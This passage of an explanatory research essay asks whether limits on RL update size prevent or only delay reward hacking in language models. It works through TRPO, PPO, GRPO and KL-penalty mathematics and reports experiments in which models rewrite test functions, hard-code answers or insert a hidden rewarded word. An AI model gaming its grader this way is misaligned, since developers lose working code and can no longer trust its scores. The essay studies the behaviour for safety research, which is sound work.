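# Do limits on update size prevent reward hacking or only delay it?

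## What step limits do, and what "prevent" and "delay" mean

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model grades each attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after the first stage of training, for tasks such as programming, mathematics and conversation. Because the grade is only a proxy for what the developers want, a model can learn to score well while failing at the intended task. This is called reward hacking, and a particular strategy for doing it is called an exploit.

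Most reinforcement learning algorithms limit how far the model may change at each update. Engineers introduced these limits mainly to keep training stable, not to prevent reward hacking. But learning an exploit changes the model's behaviour, so limiting change might also limit hacking. Whether it does depends on what each limit restricts and what counts as prevention.

### A model that can rewrite its own tests

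Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained two small language models, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. In their main environment the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but it never shows that function. The model can therefore write a run_tests() of its own, and the grader will run it. A version that checks nothing lets any code through. The reward for one attempt is

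$$R = 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}(\text{code compiles}) + 3\cdot\mathbf{1}(\text{passes the real tests, or passes the model's own}).$$

A correct solution and a broken solution with a permissive test function both earn 3.5. A broken solution without such a function earns 0.5 if it compiles. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* covers a coding environment with the same kind of loophole, again with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

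The formula for $R$ is the proxy reward, the score used in training. The true reward is the outcome the designers want, here code that passes the real tests. Each sampled attempt is a rollout, and the hack rate is the share of rollouts that use the exploit. Deng and colleagues count any rollout with a sabotaged run_tests() as a hack, even if its code is correct or the sabotage fails to earn the reward. Their hack rate therefore measures how often the model tampers with the tests, which is slightly higher than how often it earns the reward with incorrect code.

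The model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, is the policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the conflict between the two rewards in terms of pairs of policies. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

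$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. They proved that when every probabilistic policy is available, any proxy is hackable unless it or the true reward is constant, or the two rank all policies the same way. They deliberately defined hackability by whether such a change exists, regardless of the route that training takes. They left to future work the case in which a developer optimises a hackable proxy only to a limited extent, which includes limits on update size.

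### How a reward becomes an update

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus everything written so far, $a_t$ the next token, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to that token. A policy-gradient method samples a batch of rollouts and estimates, for each token, an advantage $\hat A_t$: how much better the result was than expected. It then moves the parameters along

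$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\hat g,$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less so. The formula contains no term for whether the advantage came from honest work. It also contains no term for anything that nobody sampled, so an exploit gets direct reinforcement only after it has turned up in some rollout. If one rollout in a thousand used the exploit, a batch of 256 would contain at least one instance about 23% of the time (own calculation).

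The estimate $\hat g$ is reliable only near the policy that produced the batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that reusing one batch for several steps with no restraint often produces "destructively large policy updates". The paper compared methods on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Training with no restraint averaged −0.39, mostly because one robot ended up far worse than random. Training with the paper's preferred restraint averaged 0.82.

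### Limits on a single step

Trust region policy optimization, or TRPO, restrains the update most literally. It measures the change in KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the exploit's share of rollouts goes from 10% to 12% and nothing else changes, the divergence is about 0.002 nats (own calculation). At every update, TRPO looks for the policy that most improves the estimated reward, subject to a bound $\delta$ on the divergence averaged over the batch (the average is written $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$):

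$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)\right) \le \delta.$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines the trust region as the set of policies that satisfy this kind of bound around the latest policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) sets $\delta$ to 0.01 in all its experiments.

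Pinsker's inequality, which *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) applies to this constraint, bounds the change in the probability of any event by $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, or about 0.07 for a limit of 0.01 nats. If a whole response is treated as one action, a single update could therefore raise an exploit's share of rollouts by at most about seven percentage points on average. A rare exploit can gain fewer points, but its share can grow by a large factor. An exploit in 0.1% of rollouts could rise to at most about 1.35% in one update, more than a thirteenfold increase (own calculation). The bound also holds only on average over situations. TRPO's theory calls for a bound in every situation, but Schulman and colleagues found that impractical to enforce, so the policy may move much further on a few prompts than the average suggests.

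The theory behind TRPO also makes clear what the limit is for. Let $\eta(\pi)$ now stand for the expected total reward of a policy, and $L(\pi)$ for the estimate of that reward made with data from the old policy. Schulman and colleagues proved that

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}}),$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the problem. Maximising the right-hand side at every step guarantees that expected reward never falls. But the reward in the theorem is whatever reward the designer supplied. If tampering with tests raises it, steady improvement includes steady improvement at tampering.

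Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, aims for similar stability with less computation. It tracks, for each sampled token, the ratio of new to old probability, $r_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, and maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left(\min\left(r_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$, the setting that scored best in the robotics comparison, and suppose the token that opens a home-made run_tests() starts with probability 10% and has a positive advantage of 1. Raising the probability to 12% brings both the ratio and the term to 1.2. At 13% the ratio is 1.3, but the term is the smaller of 1.3 and 1.2, so it stays at 1.2 and its gradient for that token is zero. If the probability instead drops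 to 7%, the term is 0.7 and the gradient still pushes the probability back up. With a negative advantage, the gradient is zero below 8%. The range is proportional to the old probability, so the same setting stops rewarding increases at 0.12% for a token that began at 0.1%, and at 60% for one that began at 50%.

PPO's clipping discourages large policy changes but does not strictly limit them. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) says that clipping approximates a trust region by removing the incentive to leave the range. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR ELSE*, point out that it puts no hard bound on the optimiser's step, the KL divergence or cumulative drift. At the start of each batch, every ratio equals 1, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. Clipping therefore doesn't affect the first step, and a large enough learning rate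 can carry a ratio past the limit. If a ratio overshoots to 1.5, the objective is flat there and provides no gradient to bring it back. All tokens also share the same parameters, so an update that favours one token can push another further past its limit. When Rane and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with two clipped methods, one drifted substantially further from the sampling policy than the other. The methods differed in several respects, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap, but clipping alone evidently did not determine how far the policy moved.

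The method that drifted further was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Deng and colleagues also used for the test-rewriting runs. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and changes the advantage. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

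Suppose that in a group of sixteen responses, fifteen compile but fail, scoring 0.5 each, and one rewrites the tests and scores 3.5. The exploit then has an advantage of about 3.9. If eight of the sixteen had scored 3.5, each would have an advantage of 1 (own calculations). A rare success therefore gets a strong push, whether or not it was honest. The clip range is the same in both cases. *ETR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this uniformity as a defect of GRPO, since it cuts off large, informative updates on hard problems. The same limit might be useful against exploits, because it can cut off large updates toward them too.

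The learning rate is the simplest limit. It scales how far the parameters move, whereas TRPO and PPO act on how far the output probabilities move. Schulman and colleagues showed that bounding the distance between old and new parameters gives the ordinary policy-gradient update. The same parameter distance can change behaviour negligibly at one point in training and greatly at another, so a low learning rate slows change but doesn't guarantee any particular limit on it. Deng and colleagues used a default learning rate of $7\times10^{-5}$ and also tried $3\times10^{-5}$ and $1\times10^{-5}$.

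The entropy bonus does not really belong among these restraints, though it is often listed with them. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the options, and the bonus adds a multiple of it to the objective. Schulman and colleagues included one in PPO's general objective to ensure enough exploration. The bonus does not refer to any earlier policy, so it does not hold the current policy near one. It keeps the policy sampling rare outputs, which may be exploits or better honest solutions.

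Clipping affects exploration, so a tighter step limit can change what the model samples as well as how fast it learns from the samples. When Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO, its entropy fell to almost nothing at a clip range of 0.2. At 0.28 the entropy did not collapse, but it fluctuated and kept rising late in training.

### Where the distance starts

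TRPO's bound, PPO's clip range and the learning rate are step limits, which restrain how far each update moves the policy. Each update starts from the policy the last one produced, so small steps can add up to a large distance.

An anchored limit measures from a fixed starting policy instead. In the usual form, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}(R) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

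where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The price applies to the total distance, however many updates it took to cover, which is why an anchored limit might hold back an exploit that a step limit would merely slow down. GRPO in its standard form has both kinds, a clip range around the policy that sampled the batch and a KL penalty towards the reference.

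The phrase "KL penalty" can refer to either a step limit or an anchored penalty. Schulman and colleagues also tested a version of PPO that penalizes KL divergence from the policy as it was before the current update. It doubles the penalty's weight when an update overshoots its target distance by more than half, and halves the weight when an update falls well short. This penalty is a step limit, although it shares most of its formula with the anchored penalty. Readers can tell the two apart by checking which policy the penalty compares the current one with, and whether that policy changes during training.

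### Three outcomes that look alike for a while

The onset of hacking is the training step at which the exploit's share of rollouts first passes a stated threshold, which Deng and colleagues set at half. If a developer tightens a limit and sees less hacking, the onset has moved later or has not arrived. The final hack rate, the level at which the share settles if training continues, also matters.

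Prevention means that the hack rate stays low however long training runs. Reduction means that it settles higher than that, but below its level under the looser limit. Delay means that it reaches the same level as under the looser limit, but later. A limit can both delay and reduce hacking, so that it comes later and settles at a lower rate.

The invented numbers below show why a short run cannot tell these apart.

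| Run | Hack rate at step 200 | Onset (half of rollouts) | Final hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose limit | 78% | step 90 | 80% |
| Tight limit, prevention | 1% | never | 1% |
| Tight limit, reduction | 1% | never | 30% |
| Tight limit, delay | 1% | step 600 | 80% |

If training stops at step 200, the three tight runs provide identical evidence. Each is a censored run, meaning that it ended before onset, and it shows only that onset did not come before the last step. The reduction row also shows that a run with no onset can still include hacking, since a model that cheats in 30% of its rollouts never crosses a threshold of half.

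When a run is censored, meaning it ends without onset, Deng and colleagues record its last step as the onset. This works for scoring predictions, but it assigns a definite onset to a run whose onset would have come later, if at all. Their results appear to include a clear case. They ran the 4-billion-parameter model ten times in each of eight training set-ups, repeatedly split the ten runs into two halves, and checked how well the median onset of one half predicted that of the other. For the seven set-ups at the default learning rate, the average error was between 9% and 45%, because repeated runs differ a good deal. For the set-up with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, the error was zero to four decimal places, as was the error for the earliest fifth of runs. Real onsets do not agree that closely. All ten runs probably ended without onset and received the same last step, but this is an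 inference from the zeros, and the paper does not report it.

If the inference is right, cutting the learning rate by more than half kept the exploit from taking over throughout training. Runs of that model averaged only about 193 steps (my calculation from the totals), so they can't establish whether the exploit would still have been held off at step 400 or step 2,000.

Longer training is the obvious remedy, but Deng and colleagues, like many developers, shrink the learning rate during each run. If the hack rate levels off near the end of such a schedule, the cause may be that the updates have become tiny, so it would be a mistake to treat that plateau as the final hack rate. A convincing test has to keep the updates at a meaningful size past the point where the run with the looser limit began hacking. Even then, a finite run can only make prevention more plausible, though a single late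 onset of hacking would rule it out for that set-up.

There are three views on whether limits prevent reward hacking or only delay it. The first is that they only delay it, because the exploit is still rewarded and each permitted step can still move the model towards it, so a tighter limit just means more steps. The second is that a tight enough restraint can keep the model from ever reaching the exploit, especially if it holds the model close to a starting policy that behaves well. The third is that the limit affects how fast the model changes, but where it ends up depends on whether honest work earns more reward than cheating.

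## The case that step limits only delay exploitation

Step limits may only delay exploitation because they don't change the reward. If tampering with the tests earns more reward than solving the problem at the first update, and nobody fixes the loophole, tampering can still earn more at the thousandth. On this view, a limit slows training without changing the behavior it leads to, so a developer who halves the permitted step should expect the same final hack rate after more updates.

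The argument requires that the exploit earn more on average than the policy's other behavior, that it appear in some rollouts, and that training continue with steps of a meaningful size. Under these conditions, the mathematics supports the view that step limits only delay exploitation.

### How small steps add up

Suppose an exploit's probability grows by a factor of 1.2 at every update, the point at which PPO's clip range of 0.2 stops rewarding further increases. An exploit that starts in 0.16% of rollouts reaches 50% in about 32 updates. One that starts at one in a million takes about 72, and one that starts at one in a billion takes about 110 (own calculations). The last exploit starts more than a million times rarer than the first but takes only about three and a half times as long. With a clip range of 0.02, the same increases take about 291, 663 and 1,012 updates. Each exploit takes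 roughly nine times as many updates with the tighter clip, but it still reaches 50%.

TRPO limits each update by KL divergence, and there small steps can add up faster than their number suggests. For a small change $d$ in the parameters, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 d^{\top} F d$, where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to the parameters. Divergence therefore grows with the square of the distance. If $N$ updates each use their full allowance $\delta$, the total is

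$$D_N \approx N^2\delta \ \text{ if all point the same way}, \qquad D_N \approx N\delta \ \text{ on average, if the directions are random}.$$

At TRPO's usual limit of 0.01 nats per update, ten updates in the same direction move the policy about 1 nat from its starting point, while ten in random directions move it about 0.1 (own derivation). Sampling noise adds up like the random updates. A loophole that yields reward at every update pushes the policy in a common direction, so the divergence it causes grows at the faster rate.

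The approximation is accurate only over short distances, but the exact calculation is easy for a policy with two possible outcomes. If every update used its full 0.01 nats to make the exploit more likely, the exploit's share would rise from 0.16% to 50% in about eleven updates. With a limit a hundred times tighter, this would still take only about a hundred updates, because the distance each update can move is proportional to the square root of the limit (own calculations). Real updates also use part of the limit on other changes, so these counts are minimums.

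### How fast an exploit grows

A policy with two actions also shows how the speed of learning depends on how rare the exploit is. Let $p$ be the probability of the exploit, and let training adjust a single parameter, the log-odds $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the exploit earns $\Delta$ more than the honest action, expected reward is a constant plus $p\Delta$. Since $dp/dz = p(1-p)$, the gradient of expected reward with respect to $z$ is $\Delta\,p(1-p)$.

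Plain policy gradient moves $z$ at the learning rate $\eta$ times this gradient. Converting the movement of $z$ back into a change in $p$ brings in the factor $p(1-p)$ a second time:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\Delta\,\big(p(1-p)\big)^2.$$

A rare exploit thus grows slowly for two reasons. It seldom appears in a batch, so few updates raise its log-odds, and each increase in log-odds barely changes a probability that is close to zero. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the equivalent of the first effect for individual tokens. Under plain policy gradient, a token's score changes by the product of the learning rate, the token's probability and its advantage.

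Natural gradient, which TRPO approximates, divides the gradient by the Fisher information so that equal steps change the output probabilities by comparable amounts. Here the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, which leaves $z$ moving at a constant speed:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\Delta\,p(1-p).$$

This is the replicator equation, which evolutionary game theorists use to describe how a successful strategy spreads, as Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

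When only the exploit makes rewards differ within a group, the standard deviation by which GRPO divides each advantage is $\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the law becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\big(p(1-p)\big)^{3/2}.$$

If nothing else varies within the group, GRPO pushes as hard towards an exploit worth a hundredth of a point as towards one worth ten points, because the size of the reward gap cancels out (own derivation).

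Integrating from a starting hack probability $p_0$ to one half gives the time to onset. With $L = \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$, this time is $L/(\eta\Delta)$ under natural gradient, $4\sinh(L/2)/\eta$ with group normalisation, and $(2L + 2\sinh L)/(\eta\Delta)$ under plain policy gradient. For a rare exploit, halving $p_0$ adds a fixed number of steps under natural gradient, multiplies the delay by about 1.4 with group normalisation, and doubles it under plain policy gradient.

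In all three laws, the learning rate only rescales time, so a run with a tenth of the learning rate follows the same curve ten times more slowly. If the rate decays during the run, progress along the curve depends on the sum of the rates over all steps. A schedule that decays to zero can therefore stop the policy partway along the curve, but a longer schedule would move it further.

More general results also suggest that step limits only delay exploitation. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that policy gradient on a table of states and actions converges to the policy with the highest reward, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates. The proof requires that every state have some chance of being the starting state. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that when training adjusts only the weights in a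 mixture of fixed behaviours, the weight of every behaviour with less than the highest average reward falls to zero under continuous gradient ascent. Both results assume that updates follow the expected gradient exactly, without the noise of finite batches.

Barzdukas and colleagues then tested the idea on a language model. They fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, with roughly equal probability. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone, which rewarded only correct answers, raised Alice's share to nearly 100% across five random seeds. Accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to zero, although they differed from the A questions only in their label, because the model had learned to respond as Alice, who refused them.

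Their theorem also covers ties. If two behaviours share the highest reward, the one that starts out more frequent gains on the other. An exploit that only earns the same reward as honest work is therefore not guaranteed to win, which leaves room for the view that honest work can.

### A keyword planted in forest stories

An experiment in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) varied the initial hack rate directly. Prime Intellect is a company that sells model training as a service. Its researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per step and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. The reward combined a visible score for the task with a hidden score for using one particular word:

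$$R = (1-w)\cdot\text{visible} + w\cdot\text{hidden}.$$

The prompt never mentioned the hidden word. Checking the response for that word shows unambiguously whether this kind of exploit occurred.

Most of the company's experiments used prompts with a list of checkable rules, such as a ban on commas. To study rarity, the researchers instead asked for a story about an ancient forest, with no rules, and did a separate run for each of six words. Some words were more closely related to forests than others, so the untrained model used some often and others hardly ever. The table gives each word's measured onset, which is the step at which it appeared in half of the stories, and the onset that the growth laws predict when scaled to match "forgotten" at 11 steps (own calculations).

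| Word | Initial rate | Measured onset | Natural gradient | Group-normalised | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 (fitted) | 11 (fitted) | 11 (fitted) |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 63 | 220 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 87 | 421 |

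The word "Tuesday", which has almost no natural place in a forest story, rose from about one story in 640 to 47.7% of stories and was still climbing when the run ended. The run is technically censored, but it stopped just short of the threshold. The company concluded that rare hacks are slow rather than impossible.

None of the laws fits all the measured onsets. Natural gradient predicts the onset for "midnight" exactly, but its predictions are a little over half the measured time for "ocean" and "copper" and less than a third of it for "Tuesday". Group normalisation comes within seven steps for "ocean", but its predictions are too late for "midnight" and "copper" and too early for "Tuesday". Plain policy gradient predicts onsets at about two and a half to five times the measured time.

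The plain law has the worst fit, but it should apply if the company used its own default settings. The company's account of the experiment describes an advantage only as whether a rollout did better or worse than the group average. Prime Intellect's *bring your own algorithms*, a page of the documentation for its training software, defines the default advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. Users can turn normalisation on, so it is uncertain which law applies, but the default is the most likely setting.

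The optimiser may account for much of the gap. The laws assume that the size of a step is proportional to the size of the gradient. Adam, the family of optimisers that most developers of language models use, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a small gradient can still produce a full-sized step. That would speed up changes to rare words relative to what the laws predict. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that measured changes in a model's entropy correlated only weakly with a formula derived for plain gradient descent, and suggests a similar explanation, that the formula did not match the optimiser actually used.

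Finite batches probably slowed the growth of the rarest words. At the initial rates, a batch of 128 stories had an 87% chance of containing "midnight", but only a 45% chance for "ocean", 33% for "copper" and 18% for "Tuesday" (own calculations). The laws describe smooth growth, but most of the early batches for the two rarest words contained no uses of the word to reinforce. "Tuesday" may also have required a larger change in the stories. As its use rose, "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, which may mean the model had shifted to a different kind of story, where a weekday fitted more easily. "Copper" fitted into the existing stories, as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and its rise caused almost no change in the use of other words.

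The initial rates are also rough. All six equal a whole number of hits in 640 samples (535, 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1). If the researchers measured them that way, the rate for "Tuesday" rests on a single story, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9% (own calculation). Prime Intellect reports that above an initial rate of about 1%, each doubling reduces the number of steps needed by three to five, and that the relationship flattens below that. But only two of the words that started above 1% still had to rise, which is too few to establish a shape. Between "midnight" and "ocean", each halving of the initial rate added about 15 steps, so the curve gets steeper there.

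The table shows one unreplicated run per word, which is too little data to determine which law is correct. It does support the qualitative claim that a lower initial rate meant a later onset, and every word whose run lasted long enough took over. If the company kept its defaults, this happened under a step limit, because the default loss included a KL term that compared the model with the policy that had generated the rollouts. That loss had no term measuring distance from the original model.

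The steps were also large. Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations* gives $10^{-4}$ as the default learning rate of the company's hosted service, which trains a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter. The company's practical guidance lists raising the rate from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ as one way to train more aggressively, at a higher risk of collapse. Under any of the growth laws, the lower rate would have moved "forgotten" from step 11 to step 110, beyond the end of the run, and the rarer words later still, so all five words that began below half would have looked safe at step 100 (own calculation).

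The effect of a limit also depends on whether it caps absolute or relative change. In a later version of the software, Prime Intellect made the default a rule that discards a token once its probability has changed by more than a fixed absolute amount, documented as 0.3. A token at 50% could rise to 80% before the rule applied, a factor of 1.6, while a token at 0.1% could rise to 30.1%, a factor of about 300. An absolute limit therefore restrains common behaviour but barely restrains a rare exploit, whereas PPO's clip range holds both to the same multiple.

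### An exploit has to turn up first

Compounding starts only once there is something to compound. If an exploit has probability $p$ in each rollout, and training samples $B$ rollouts at each of $T$ steps, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$P(\text{discovery}) = 1-(1-p)^{BT}.$$

The formula assumes that rollouts are independent and that $p$ stays constant until discovery. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression for the chance that a batch of answers contains a correct one.

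The keyword runs sampled 12,800 stories each, so a word that occurs in 0.16% of stories was almost certain to appear. An exploit that occurs once in a million samples would have had a 1.3% chance of appearing, and one that occurs once in a billion would have had a chance of about 1 in 78,000. With 256 rollouts per step, the one-in-a-million exploit would take about 2,700 steps to have a 50% chance of appearing at least once (own calculations). The 72 updates in the compounding arithmetic therefore include only updates whose batch contained the exploit.

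A single appearance of the exploit may not be enough for the model to learn it. If each appearance multiplies the exploit's probability by 1.2, the waits between appearances shrink slowly and add up to about six times the first wait, or roughly 23,000 steps for the one-in-a-million exploit. With a factor of 1.02, they add up to about 51 times the first wait, or roughly 200,000 steps (own calculations). A tight step limit and a low initial rate therefore multiply each other's effect. Both figures are still delays, but for a developer whose run lasts a few hundred steps, they are practically the same as prevention. The protection weakens as the number of rollouts grows. Deng and colleagues' collection of runs contains more than 19.3 million rollouts, in which a one-in-a-million exploit would be expected to appear about 19 times.

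Deng and colleagues tried between 16 and 64 rollouts per prompt and found that generating more can make reward hacking start earlier. They attribute this to a rare hack having more chances to appear and be reinforced. A developer can therefore undo some of the delay from a step limit by generating more rollouts, even if the limit stays the same.

If an exploit's probability is exactly zero, more updates or more samples won't raise it, since zero times 1.2 is still zero. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero on their own. As Wu and colleagues note, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every permitted response some positive chance, though many responses are too unlikely to show up in practice.

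However, sampling settings can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. Deng and colleagues generated rollouts at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and with top-p at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together cover 95% of the probability. In a choice between two tokens, if one had a probability of 0.1%, the temperature would lower that to about 0.005%, and top-p would then remove the token (own calculation). An exploit that depends on such a token can't appear until other updates have made the token more likely.

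*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) shows this consequence on a task without reward hacking, where the same mathematics applies. The starting model never found a solution to a graph problem. Four training methods received no reward and ended with no successes, including two that ran for about five times as long as the others. The size of the steps was irrelevant because there was no reward to learn from. When the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, every method solved the task.

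The probability of an exploit can also fall before the model first discovers it. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to thousands of attempts per question. One trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model never had, but it no longer solved 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that training tends to lower the probability of correct answers that were unlikely to begin with and to reinforce whatever the model already favoured. Both results concern correct answers, but if rare exploits behave the same way, a frequent honest strategy could crowd out an exploit before it ever earned a reward.

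Exploits with several parts are harder still to learn. If a hack needs three independent choices, each with a 1% chance, the complete hack has a one-in-a-million chance, and the first choice earns no reward without the other two. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a theoretical model of multi-step tasks in which training succeeds only if the starting model picks the right step often enough. Below that threshold, training can reinforce inferior routes that sometimes reach the answer by luck. In such tasks, a hack can therefore be too rare to learn. Prime Intellect's claim that no hack is rare enough to be safe goes well beyond its data, which came from single words, the rarest of which began at about one story in 640.

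### Small models, planted exploits and an interested company

The company that ran the keyword experiment had a commercial interest in the result. In the post that reported it, the company also launched a programme of free training credits and prizes for people who run reward-hacking experiments on its platform, and advertised that such a run costs less than a dollar. A result that is cheap to reproduce and invites more experiments helps promote that programme. However, the company released the environment, so outsiders can check the onsets. A bigger problem for interpreting the result is that the company reported neither the weight $w$ on the hidden word nor the number of runs behind each onset.

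The set-up also favoured the exploit. The forest prompt had no rules to satisfy, so the visible score offered little or no competing reward. When the company used prompts with rules, the difficulty of the honest task considerably changed the pace of hacking. A planted keyword is also about as simple as an exploit can be, since a single word anywhere in the text earns the reward every time, without any planning or understanding of the grader.

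Deng and colleagues' programming runs partly address this objection, because their model had to write working test code or hard-code answers to earn the reward dishonestly. They too saw training amplify rare behaviour. In their second environment, the grader accepted any program that passed the examples printed in the prompt. At first, clear hard-coding of the example answers was much rarer than flawed programs that happened to pass, but it came to dominate as training continued.

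However, their runs do not reproduce the ordering in the keyword table. A policy with a higher initial hack rate sometimes took substantially longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. The order of the training problems also affected timing. Four curricula that the researchers designed and picked with the help of a simulator had onsets 96.6% later on average than four standard orderings of the same kind of problems. Rarity is therefore one of several influences on timing, and a growth law fitted to one set-up can't safely predict onset in another.

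The delay argument is built into the simulator, which tracks the log-odds of correct work and of hacking for each problem and uses the learning rate only to multiply each change. Fitted to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onsets of hacking in eight set-ups of the larger model with an average error of 11.3%. This is little evidence that step size only rescales time, because only one of the eight set-ups used a different learning rate. All ten runs in that set-up probably ended before onset, so the simulator's perfect score on it adds little support.

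Larger models have sometimes failed to find an exploit. In *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI report that their first attempts to elicit hacking through reinforcement learning alone failed, mostly on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, but the 7-billion-parameter version did so only after fine-tuning on data that included examples of hacking. It then reached a peak hack rate of about 96%, well above the smaller model's. The fine-tuning may have changed more than the initial hack rate, but the larger model had probably lacked a first example of hacking for reinforcement learning to amplify.

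## The case that limits can protect

The delay argument assumes that every update pushes the policy towards the exploit and nothing pushes it back, which is roughly true when only the size of each step is limited. An anchored limit adds an opposing force that grows as the exploit spreads. If this force balances the push from the reward while the exploit is still rare, the hack rate settles at that low level and more training doesn't raise it. The best argument that limits protect therefore applies to limits on total distance rather than on step size.

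### How a KL penalty sets the final hack rate

Take the policy with two actions again. The exploit starts at probability $p_0$, has probability $p$ during training, and earns $\Delta$ more than the alternative. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, training maximises

$$p\,\Delta - \beta\left(p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

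$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

The exploit's odds end at $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times their starting value. The learning rate, clip range and number of updates do not appear in this factor, so they affect how long the policy takes to reach the final odds but not what those odds are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the general version in its proofs, where the optimum multiplies the starting probability of every output by a factor that depends only on that output's reward.

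The table applies the formula to an exploit with a reward advantage of 1 (own calculations). The first starting rate is the one for "Tuesday", the rarest word in Prime Intellect's experiment.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Final share, starting at 0.16% | Final share, starting at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about $10^{43}$ | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 97% | 2.2% |
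| 0.2 | 148 | 19% | 0.015% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.2% | 0.0007% |

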